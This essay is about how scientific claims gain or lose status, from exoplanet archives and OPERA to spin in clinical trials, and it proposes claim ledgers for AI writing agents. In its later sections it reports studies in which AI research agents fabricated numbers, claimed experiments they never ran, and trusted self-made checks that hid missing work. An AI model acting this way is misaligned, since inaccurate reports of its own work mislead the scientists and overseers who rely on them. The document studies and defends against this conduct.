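Several organizations keep lists of exoplanets, with different criteria for inclusion. NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive* sets four conditions: the object has at most 30 times Jupiter's mass, it is not free-floating, follow-up work has made a false positive unlikely, and the information is in peer-reviewed publications. The archive's staff judge whether the third condition is met. Discoverers can publish their claims but cannot add their own planet to the list. The Exoplanet Encyclopaedia's *Readme* (2015) sets the limit at 60 Jupiter masses, so an object of 40 Jupiter masses can appear in that list but not in NASA's. It also says that a uniform degree of credibility is impossible and that users should judge each detection for themselves.

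Staff at the NASA archive also withdraw planets on the basis of a published refutation. Before July 2022 they removed the entry and its data. They now keep it with the status "False Positive Planet", and NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Targets Excluded from the Archive* explains that they are restoring the entries they removed earlier. This is a clear improvement, because deleting an entry left anyone who had used it with no explanation.

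Kepler-854b was listed as a planet but turned out to be a small star. A dip in starlight shows only how large an object is compared with its star. SciTechDaily reports that when the Gaia space telescope measured the star better, astronomers found that the object was three times the size of Jupiter, which is too large for any planet. They had read the dip correctly, but the validation relied on a wrong estimate of the star's size. Prajwal Niraula, the astronomer who noticed the error, then checked more than 2,000 other Kepler planets for the same problem. He could do this because the catalogue recorded which star each planet's validation depended on.

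### OPERA and BICEP2

A team without such a gatekeeper has to decide the status of its own result. Two teams with results above 5σ made opposite choices, and both results were wrong.

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos, nearly massless particles, after they traveled 730 km through the Earth's crust from CERN. In September 2011 its team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with a significance of about 6σ. The team called this an anomaly, wrote that some unknown systematic effect might explain it, declined to interpret it theoretically, and asked other laboratories to check it. Some members thought even this cautious report was premature and kept their names off the paper.

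Two theorists outside the team, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow, soon objected that neutrinos faster than light would have lost much of their energy on the way, and the ones that reached Gran Sasso had not. That autumn OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which ruled out some explanations, and the 20 neutrinos it recorded were early by about the same amount. In February 2012 the team reported finding a badly connected optical cable, which delayed the signal to its clock, and a smaller fault in the clock itself. The final version of its paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that neutrinos in a new run that May arrived within 0.6 nanoseconds of light's arrival time, with a systematic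 uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds.

BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that studied the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Many cosmologists believe that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant, a process called inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarization of that light. In March 2014 its team announced at a press conference that it had found the pattern, which it presented as the first direct evidence of inflation. A companion paper, *BICEP2 II* (2014), refers to "a significant detection of B-mode polarization".

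Dust in our galaxy also produces B-modes. Within weeks, critics argued that the team had underestimated the dust, partly because one of its estimates came from a conference slide of preliminary Planck satellite data. In the journal version, the team dropped that estimate and conceded that dust might explain the entire signal. A joint analysis with the Planck team in early 2015 found no significant evidence of gravitational waves.

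The physicist Adam Falkowski, quoted in The Wire, attributed both episodes to "embarrassing errors" by the experimenters. That description fits OPERA's cable problem better than BICEP2, which detected real B-modes. Ade, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *BICEP2 / Keck Array V*, measured them again with a sister instrument at the same frequency, 150 GHz. The original BICEP2 paper could truthfully have claimed a detection of B-modes. The mistake was to also claim to know their cause, which observations at one frequency could not settle.

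The 5σ threshold did not reveal the problem in either case. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that the threshold is not designed to compensate for systematic errors. New data did not help OPERA at first either, because the timing signal for the second set of neutrinos went through the same cable. Because OPERA's team was cautious, its paper contained no claim of new physics to retract, whereas BICEP2's team had to retreat from the most prominent sentence in its announcement. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator still resigned in March 2012, after colleagues had criticized how they handled the affair.

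### Fields where nobody decides

Most researchers work without a collaboration board or an official list, though their preprints may carry a warning. Every preprint on medRxiv, a server for medical research, has a notice that nobody has peer-reviewed it and that doctors should not use it to guide treatment. The notice is useful to a journalist who doesn't know what a preprint is, but it is the same for a careful trial with 10,000 patients and a pilot with 12.

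An editor then decides whether to publish the paper, usually on the advice of two or three peer reviewers. The editor doesn't decide whether the main claim is confirmed, and ordinary articles have no field for recording that. Registered Reports at least stop the editor from choosing papers by outcome. If other teams replicate the finding, it gradually enters review articles and textbooks. If they fail, the original paper usually stays unchanged and readers have to search for the failure, because journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct but rarely for a failed replication.

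The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why this works as well as it does. In a 1942 essay, he named "organized skepticism" as one of four norms of science, meaning that scientists suspend judgment about a claim until they have examined it by empirical and logical standards. He was describing an institution more than a temperament, so individual scientists may love their own theories as long as they have to expose them to people who don't. Ian Mitroff later interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found many of them strongly attached to their own hypotheses. Some thought science needed such attachment. Mitroff saw this as a challenge to Merton's norms, but it is compatible with organized skepticism if other people reliably question the hypotheses. CMS assigns three people to do this, while a diffuse field relies on volunteers and most of its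 papers get none.

### What other fields could copy

| | Published criterion | Fresh data | Who decides | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS and CMS | 3σ and 5σ | Expected below 5σ | Colleagues outside the analysis team | "Preliminary" |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | Four conditions for listing | Follow-up observations | Archive staff, using peer-reviewed papers | Candidate, confirmed or false positive |
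| medRxiv | None for confirmation | Not required | Nobody | One notice for all preprints |
| Ordinary journal | None for confirmation | Rarely required | Nobody; an editor decides on publication | Usually none |

Fields without particle accelerators can also use all four features in the columns. Setting a criterion and adding a label take little effort. A label is most useful on the figure or number itself, because people copy those without the surrounding text, and a writing agent may receive nothing else. Fresh data are most useful when they don't share the fault that might have produced the first result. CMS could test the 750 GeV bump with a different detector, but OPERA's second run used the same clock as its first. An AI critic that reruns the experimenter's code on the same files is more like OPERA's second run.

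Requiring a separate decider can delay publication. ATLAS (2020) acknowledged that approval can be "a long and sometimes painful process" that outlasts a student's or postdoc's time on the experiment. This is a serious problem for young researchers, who need papers to get jobs. Preliminary status partly solves it, because the collaboration can release a result before the paper is finished. The 750 GeV bump, for example, became public in the same year that ATLAS recorded the data. Delay does more harm when people could benefit from a result before anyone can confirm it, which is why drug regulators sometimes grant conditional approval.

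Such bodies also make mistakes, both by accepting false results and by holding back sound ones. Kepler-854b stayed on the list of planets for years, and a uniform 5σ threshold would hold back claims that most physicists already had good reason to believe, such as the production of single top quarks. But the usual alternative is to leave the decision to the authors, who are also fallible and want their result confirmed. A public list at least gives critics something definite to correct. Anyone with better data on a star can publish a refutation of its planet, and the archive's staff can then change the planet's status without the discoverers' consent.

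## How preliminary results come to be stated as fact without new evidence

In a field without an approval board or an official list, the only record of a claim's status is usually the wording of the papers that mention it. Every author who repeats the claim rewords it, and can drop a "may" or an "in a small sample" without running an experiment or telling anyone. Researchers documented this habit in human writing long before AI systems wrote papers.

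### How a claim loses its qualifiers

The French sociologist Bruno Latour spent almost two years in the 1970s observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody states them. The examples below are made up and assume that flipping the images had worked best in SIBYL's image-augmentation pilot.

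| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculation | "Perhaps flipping works better than cropping." |
| 2 | A claim with a comment on its evidence | "A small pilot gives some evidence that flipping works better than cropping." |
| 3 | A claim credited to a source | "Smith reported that flipping works better than cropping." |
| 4 | A plain assertion, as in a textbook | "Flipping works better than cropping." |
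| 5 | An unstated assumption | "We flipped the images in all our experiments." |

Latour and Woolgar call the words that qualify a statement "modalities". A statement becomes more like a fact as writers remove its modalities, and less like a fact when someone adds one back, as in "Smith claims to have shown that flipping works better". Deleting "Smith reported that" is enough to turn a type 3 statement, which has a modality, into a type 4 statement, which has none.

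Often the deletion is justified. Latour and Woolgar's main case was TRF, a hormone the brain uses to regulate the thyroid. Scientists argued for years about its structure until chemical analysis settled the question in 1969. After that, they could state the structure without explaining how anyone had found it. But a sentence of type 4 reads the same whether new evidence justified the deletion or an author just wanted a shorter sentence. Latour and Woolgar also argued that scientists' agreement produces facts, not that facts produce agreement. Many scientists reject that view, but the scale is useful without it.

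A writing agent can change a claim from type 2 (tentative) to type 4 (stated as fact) in one edit. When humans write the papers, the same change may take several papers and several years, so readers can trace it.

### One claim in 242 papers

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim is that β-amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database that addressed the claim up to October 2007. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

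Only ten of the papers relevant to the dispute had their own data on patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28. Each of the other seven patients had at most five affected fibers, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. Of the later citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Favoritism toward one laboratory does not explain this difference, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. One of those two received no later citations from the laboratory's members, although they cited other papers with primary data 104 times.

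A narrower claim about timing began as speculation and was later stated as fact. One paper suggested that deposits of β-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before the other damage, which would make β-amyloid a more likely cause. Greenberg calls this change "citation transmutation". In all, 27 papers stated the timing claim as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. They supported it with 37 citations, nine of which led to papers that did not address the timing.

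Much of the spread happened through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 63% of them ran through a single review with no data of its own, and 95% through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The second figure exaggerates the growth, because a new paper that cites a review from which 1,000 paths already lead onward adds at least 1,000 more.

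The study doesn't show that the claim is false, and it depends on one neurologist's reading of the papers. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of them, including all those with primary data. Greenberg also ran a simulation in which every supportive statement acknowledged the equivalent critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network. Authors could therefore make the claim look established by leaving out some citations, without misreporting any data.

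An AI agent or a new graduate student surveying this literature would find some 200 articles that present the claim as likely or established, and could easily mistake these repetitions of four papers for 200 pieces of evidence. Some scientists had already presented the claim this way to justify grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

### Spin in reports of clinical trials

Authors can also upgrade their own results between the results table and the conclusion. Clinical trial investigators normally choose one primary outcome in advance, and the trial properly tests only that outcome. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues studied what authors write when the primary outcome shows no significant difference. They searched randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 such trials among 205.

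Boutron's team looked for spin, meaning wording or emphasis that could mislead readers about the result. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that the team found spin in 49 of the 72 abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%). *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* reports that a third of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions.

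One common technique is to stress significant results for secondary outcomes or subgroups. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* says that readers should treat such results as exploratory. Suppose a drug fails to reduce heart attacks in a trial, and the abstract concludes that it "improved well-being and reduced heart attacks in patients under 60". Both statements may describe the data correctly, but they put exploratory findings where readers expect the confirmed one. Boutron and colleagues allowed that authors may do this out of ignorance or unconscious bias.

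Spin seems to be most common where authors interpret their numbers, such as in the conclusion, which is often the only part busy readers read. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 51 abstracts of trials without a significant primary outcome and found spin in the conclusions of 39 but in the results sections of only 23.

Registering a trial's plan publicly doesn't prevent this. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* looked at 78 acupuncture trials without a significant primary outcome. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusion in 13 of the 27 trials registered beforehand (48%) and in 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. Registration lets readers check what the primary outcome was supposed to be, but it doesn't control how the author words the conclusion.

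### Summaries by language models

A writing agent spends much of its time compressing logs into a paragraph, the paragraph into a sentence in the abstract, and that sentence into a title. Qualifiers are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models do this. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, and compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the original. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

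- The summary turns a statement about a counted group into one about a whole category, for example from "62% of participants improved" to "patients improve".
- It moves a finding from the past tense, which describes a particular sample, into the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to summarize the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. When they told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The instruction also made broad conclusions more likely across the models they tested it on. Telling a writing agent to be accurate may therefore not stop it from upgrading results.

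Peters and Chin-Yee had several OpenAI models and DeepSeek summarize full medical articles, then compared the results with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

Models also differed greatly from each other. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close. Its odds of a broad conclusion were 2.3 times the originals' and just missed statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's were 2.4 times the originals' and just reached it. The odds of a broad conclusion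 were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, was set to 0 instead of 0.7.

One can object that the study measures grammar rather than truth, since "the drug reduces pain" may be a fair conclusion from a large trial and science depends on generalizing. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this but argue that someone who asks for a summary wants what the original says. The same standard suits a writing agent, because it receives a result with a stated scope and has no evidence of its own for a wider one.

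All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine newer agents do everything from running the experiments to writing the paper. Ten scientists, nearly all of them from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own work that they believed nobody had published. These follow-ups ranged from plasma physics to materials science. One was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

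Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, a detailed specification, internet access and a powerful computer, with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds. Each of the nine agents wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers.

An automated judge then checked every paper and its code against the conditions in the specification. A paper passed on integrity if it contained no fabricated or unverifiable claims. It passed on completeness if it came with all the required files, and on sufficiency if the work met the standard the scientist had set. The agents knew these conditions from the start.

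None of the 135 papers met all the criteria. Only one was complete, and none fully satisfied the scientist's standard. Those failures are weak evidence of upgrading, because an honest paper about a method that didn't work would also fall short of the scientist's standard. The integrity failures, found in 114 papers, are more relevant. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Many papers had several of these faults.

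| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers that claim work not done | Papers that pass on integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 0 | 1 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 3 | 4 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 5 | 2 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 13 | 9 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 12 | 9 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 13 | 9 | 0 of 15 |
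| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 14 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 14 | 12 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 11 | 11 | 0 of 15 |

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed one item. But the six lowest-ranked agents would still have had no passes if Lee and colleagues had required only 90% of the items.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent reviewing its own work had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included only one setting for these families. The agent then wrote a program to check whether the experiments were complete, and copied the list of experiments from the faulty script instead of the plan.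 The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started. The agent kept trusting that figure in later reviews.

A different fault appeared in 34 of the 64 runs, where the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, saw that its method lost to the existing one on the full dataset and did worse on all three new materials. It made substantial attempts to improve the method, then wrote the paper around those outcomes. This disappoints a scientist who wanted a working method, but it is what a writing agent should do with a result it cannot confirm.

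The ranking warrants some caution, partly because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that came first. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to review anonymized papers. The scientists and the judge agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But this check covered only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scientists did not have to trace numbers back to the logs. When the judge graded 52 papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 86.5% of them. These problems could not plausibly explain the difference between 11 passes and none, but they could affect the gap between the top three.

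### Numbers that the code does not produce

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked individual numbers instead of whole papers. Their tool, FabScore, extracts every numerical result and figure label from a paper, reads the accompanying code, and runs the code where reading is not enough. It counts a claim as fabricated, regardless of intent, if the paper's description of the data or procedure doesn't match the code, or if the reported result doesn't match the code's output. It counts a claim as unverifiable if the code is missing or too incomplete to check it.

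FabScore checked 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers, classified 21.2% as fabricated, and could verify only half. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author.

| Source | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43% |
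| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81% |
| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10% |

The accepted conference papers look better than the rejected ones mainly because FabScore could check so few of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it could settle, FabScore found about 37% fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that it reported in a sample of 30 papers. Its reports of fabrication are therefore reliable, but nobody has measured how many fabrications it misses.

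One conference submission reported that its method improved on existing ones by 15–30% on real datasets. The code contained no such comparison, only hard-coded numbers with the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data". The comment accurately labeled the numbers as placeholders, but the paper reported the improvement without that label. On Latour and Woolgar's scale, the claim skipped every stage before plain assertion.

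Reviewers who read only the paper are unlikely to notice that a preliminary result has been stated as fact. AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims (13.8%) that FabScore found there. They mostly caught contradictions within the text. A well-edited paper has fewer contradictions, so editing can make a fabricated result harder to detect.

### A better paper about worse evidence

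In one of SIBYL's projects, this happened while the work was still under way. The project tried to replicate research on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into many features that people may be able to interpret. In one experiment from an early pilot, the main measure returned exactly 0.0 for 26 of the 27 saved versions of the network, which suggests a broken measure rather than a finding. SIBYL itself reviewed the pilot and rated it not ready to proceed. Under its action plan, the next step after such a rating had to be repairing the measure or the code, not scaling up.

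The project later ran a larger experiment with seven variants of the method and five replicates of each. Wang and colleagues report that the writing quality score reached 8 out of 10, while the supervisor's score fell to 4.5 and the critic's to 5. The replicates were byte-identical across nine metrics. The paper described a model with 16,384 features, but the record of the run listed 1,024. Nearly 82% of the features were inactive, and the summary file covered only three of the seven variants.

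The identical replicates are the most serious of these faults. Replicates should use different random seeds, so their results should differ at least slightly. Five copies of one run contain no more information than the original, but they appear to show that the result doesn't vary. Any difference between two variants, however small, would then look perfectly reliable. A sentence such as "the effect was consistent across five replicates" would have upgraded a single run to a replicated finding. A writing agent with only the summary numbers would have had good reason to write it.

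SIBYL's reflection step, in which the system reviews what went wrong, found the duplicates, and checks for duplicate files and feature counts followed. The writing score did not reveal the problem, because it measured how clearly the prose presented whatever numbers the writer had received. In the logs of 12 projects, Wang and colleagues counted 405 transitions from one writing stage to another, more than any other kind of transition they counted. In a second project on sparse autoencoders, the score stayed at about 6.5 through several rounds of writing. The draft at that point reported a rate of 12.3% where the raw data gave 0.0%.

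### Agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

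The papers were not rejected for dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents began with marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. The persona agent tested a rival method with the same training budget and reported that the result overturned its paper's headline claim. Before the experiment, seven of the 11 colleagues who answered the question predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or search for significant ones.

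The main agent started subagents to do parts of the work, and they invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five before the final draft. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. One human reviewer complained that the persona paper was "dense and heavily hedged".

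Yet the agents did upgrade negative results. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the failures as substantive findings. In the tabular-data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A failed pilot is as preliminary as a successful one, because small studies miss many real effects. A rule that covers only exaggerated successes would allow such claims.

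Claude Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that did not pass for integrity on any of Lee and colleagues' 15 problems. The two findings are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation in favor of an attractive conclusion, whereas Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between text, code and logs, including careless ones. The agents in the case studies also had more help, such as repeated outside reviews and the instruction to double-check subagents. Two main runs are too few to show how much that help contributed, but a repeat of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software also ended in an honestly reported negative finding.

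### Whether the problem is passing

The large differences between models suggest that invented results are avoidable and that much of the problem is temporary. Claude Opus 5 passed on integrity in none of 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 in four, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and GPT-6 Astra in 11. FARS, the newest system that Chen and colleagues examined, had by far the lowest fabrication rate. More computing time doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because Lee and colleagues found that the same agent did no better on the problems where it worked longer.

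The trend is somewhat uneven, and the samples are small. Claude Opus 5 passed fewer integrity items than the older Opus 4.8. Eleven passes in 15 papers are compatible with a true pass rate from about 45% to 92%, and the difference between four passes and six could easily be chance. The FARS papers also covered different topics from the others, so some of FARS's advantage may come from easier work.

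Even the best pass rate would be too low for a system that publishes without further checks. If GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of four in 15 applied to the 45 papers from Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, about 12 would contain at least one integrity fault, and nobody would know which ones.

Some ways of upgrading a result may persist as others disappear. A model that gets better at keeping track of its experiments will make fewer false statements about them. But the doctors who put spin on their trials had usually run them competently, and most authors in Greenberg's network had no data to misreport. They upgraded results by choosing what to emphasize, what to cite and which qualifiers to keep. Nguyen and Bagci's audit of ScientistCrew found a similar pattern in AI-written papers, where the numbers were correct but the claims were too broad. More encouragingly, Lee and colleagues' judge found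 misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 papers, none by the three best agents, though those agents were working to a specification that spelled out what an honest paper required.

Not everyone uses the best model. Someone building a paper-writing system may choose a model that anyone can download, because it is cheap or because the data must stay in-house. The three agents in the test that run on such models wrote 45 papers in total, and none passed on integrity. A rule about who may upgrade a result has to work for these systems too.

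## Recording the status of every claim

A rule against upgrading results in prose can work only if each claim's status is recorded elsewhere. The first step is therefore to keep a claim ledger that the writing agent can read but not edit, and to write the paper from it. If the agent then changes "in a pilot" to "in our experiments", the ledger still contains "pilot", and software or a reviewer can notice the mismatch.

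### SIBYL's five states

Wang and colleagues describe five states that a result passes through, from a finished run to a publishable sentence. They don't give a formal test for each one, so the table below relies partly on how they treat their own projects.

| State | What the project has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Execution completed | Code that ran and saved its output | Any sign that the output means something |
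| Pilot signal | A small run that favors one direction | The full-scale experiment |
| Analysis-ready evidence | Complete results from the planned experiment | Validation, such as a check of the controls |
| Paper-ready evidence | Validated results with a stated scope and links to their files | A check of the paper's sentence against those files |
| Audited claim | A sentence that has passed that check | Possibly, a test on fresh evidence |

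A claim moves up only after it is validated, its scope is decided, and it is linked to the logs, code and tables behind it. SIBYL's check also covers negative results and reviewers' objections, and it can allow, downgrade or block the claim. A negative result can also raise the status of work, for example when a full experiment rules out an explanation that a pilot had suggested.

Later evidence can also lower a claim's status. In one SIBYL project on sparse autoencoders, the original hypothesis predicted that certain features would be harder to use for steering a model's output. The first experiments suggested they were easier to use (correlation 0.35, p = 0.0003), and SIBYL reframed the paper around this result. A later comparison with better-matched controls gave p = 0.30, which was a reason to downgrade the new claim too.

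A project can go through these states out of order. In a second image-augmentation pilot, SIBYL had a pilot signal before it had a completed execution. It reached a "go" decision with a stated confidence of 0.88 while its records still listed two of the eight tasks as running.

None of the five states means that a claim has been confirmed. An unplanned comparison can become an audited claim if it has complete files, a narrow scope and an accurate sentence, even though nobody has tested it on fresh evidence. A ledger therefore needs a separate field for whether a claim is exploratory, like the one in Fujimura's records. Those records are also append-only. The agent can add entries but not overwrite old ones, so the earlier status stays visible when a claim's status changes. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes a research platform called AFS, adds a rule in keeping with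 de Groot's view. When AFS studies existing records, an exploratory run cannot count toward the conditions for settling a research question.

### ResearchLoop's ledger

Xia and Wang (2026), in *ResearchLoop*, describe a ledger in enough detail for someone else to build one. It is a text file in the project's repository, and each entry has eight fields:

- an identifier
- the research question that the claim helps to answer
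- the class of claim
- the statement itself
- the evidence it requires, and the gate that checks for that evidence
- its status
- the section of the paper where it may appear, if any
- a note from the audit

The "scope" field holds the paper section, so its name is slightly misleading. The data and conditions that a claim covers have to go in the statement, the note or the record of the gate's decision.

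The status field has five main values.

| Status | When a claim has it |
|---|---|
| Planned | The work that could support it has not finished. |
| Admitted | Its gate has passed, and the paper may assert it within the approved scope. |
| Blocked | Some of the required evidence is missing. |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with it. |
| Forbidden | The paper may not make it, because it goes beyond what the evidence could show. |

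Xia and Wang used the system to manage their own paper, so its ledger has real examples. The claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims stayed blocked through the first three versions of the project because they had not yet run a controlled study. They marked another claim, that two auditing methods agreed 100% of the time, as contradicted after one pilot task. A single disagreement refutes a claim of perfect agreement, although one pilot would be weak evidence against most claims. They also forbid describing a result on a public set of coding problems as a leaderboard score.

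The required evidence depends on the class of claim:

| Class | What can support it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A specification, a gate file or a ledger entry | Shows what the system requires, not whether it works |
| Process | Run reports, file lists and records of blocked work | Shows what happened in the observed project |
| Audit | A scoring rule fixed in advance, and its results | Supports the label only under that rule |
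| Empirical | Controlled runs, fixed baselines, metrics and an audit | Holds only for the conditions tested |

A smoke test, which is a quick run to see whether the code works at all, cannot support any result.

A gate is a short file that lists what must be in the repository before a claim can pass. For each item, it gives the file's type, its required location and how to check it. The software can check that the file exists, that its content matches a pattern, or that its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is unchanged. The gate also specifies whether all the items must pass or just one. People write the gates and ordinary code evaluates them, so the same files always produce the same decision. If two gates produce different decisions on a claim, the stricter decision applies.

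The admission procedure then goes as follows:

1. The software rejects any task that lacks a research question, a class of claim, an evidence requirement or a permitted scope.
2. An agent or a person carries out the task, and the software adds the resulting files to the evidence without deleting any.
3. If the run failed or required files are missing, the software records what is blocking progress, and the linked claims stay out of the paper.
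4. Otherwise it evaluates the gate for each linked claim. The claim becomes admitted if the gate passes and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it. In all other cases it stays in draft or becomes blocked, with a note of what is missing.
5. Once every gate in the current version has passed, or its claims are blocked or contradicted, the version closes. The next version can take up only what the closing record contains.

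The last step keeps blocked claims in the ledger. Xia and Wang counted 14 distinct obstacles in the first three versions of their project and carried all of them forward. A blocked entry records what evidence is missing, which helps whoever plans the next experiment. It also makes it harder for a writing agent to drop an inconvenient claim from one draft and reintroduce it as established in the next.

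### What a result licenses

A gate can confirm that the required files exist, but somebody still has to decide how strong a claim those files justify. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, breaks that decision into parts by writing a claim as Claim(h, s, b, m), where h is the hypothesis, s is the strength of the assertion, b is its boundary, or scope, and m is its modal status. Modal status is whether the sentence presents the hypothesis as possible, supported, demonstrated and so on. "Flipping may improve accuracy on CIFAR-10" and "Flipping improves accuracy on CIFAR-10" have the same hypothesis and boundary but differ in modal status, so they are different claims and need different evidence.

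Li writes E ⊩ C for "evidence E licenses claim C" and defines it by comparing what the evidence supplies with what the claim requires:

E ⊩ C if and only if Sup(E, C) ⪰ Req(C)

Req(C) is the evidence required for claim C in its field. Sup(E, C) is the support that evidence E gives C, which also depends on who or what evaluated E. The symbol ⪰ means "covers". Li doesn't reduce support to a single number, because support has several dimensions, including how direct the test was, how independent the evaluator was and how well the result reproduces. A large effect doesn't necessarily make up for an evaluator that shares the experimenter's mistakes. A license also differs from truth, since a true claim can lack one for now and a licensed claim can lose its license when better evidence arrives.

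If the evidence falls short, the authors can collect more or weaken the claim. Li's procedure for weakening it is to find the strongest licensed claims that are no stronger than the original, and there may be several. Suppose flipping did best in the image-augmentation pilot and the draft says that it improves accuracy on CIFAR-10. This could be weakened to "Flipping may improve accuracy on CIFAR-10" or to "Flipping gave the highest accuracy in a pilot on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images". Neither is a weaker version of the other, so somebody has to choose. The second is safer in a ledger, because it contains more information and an editor cannot upgrade it by deleting "may".

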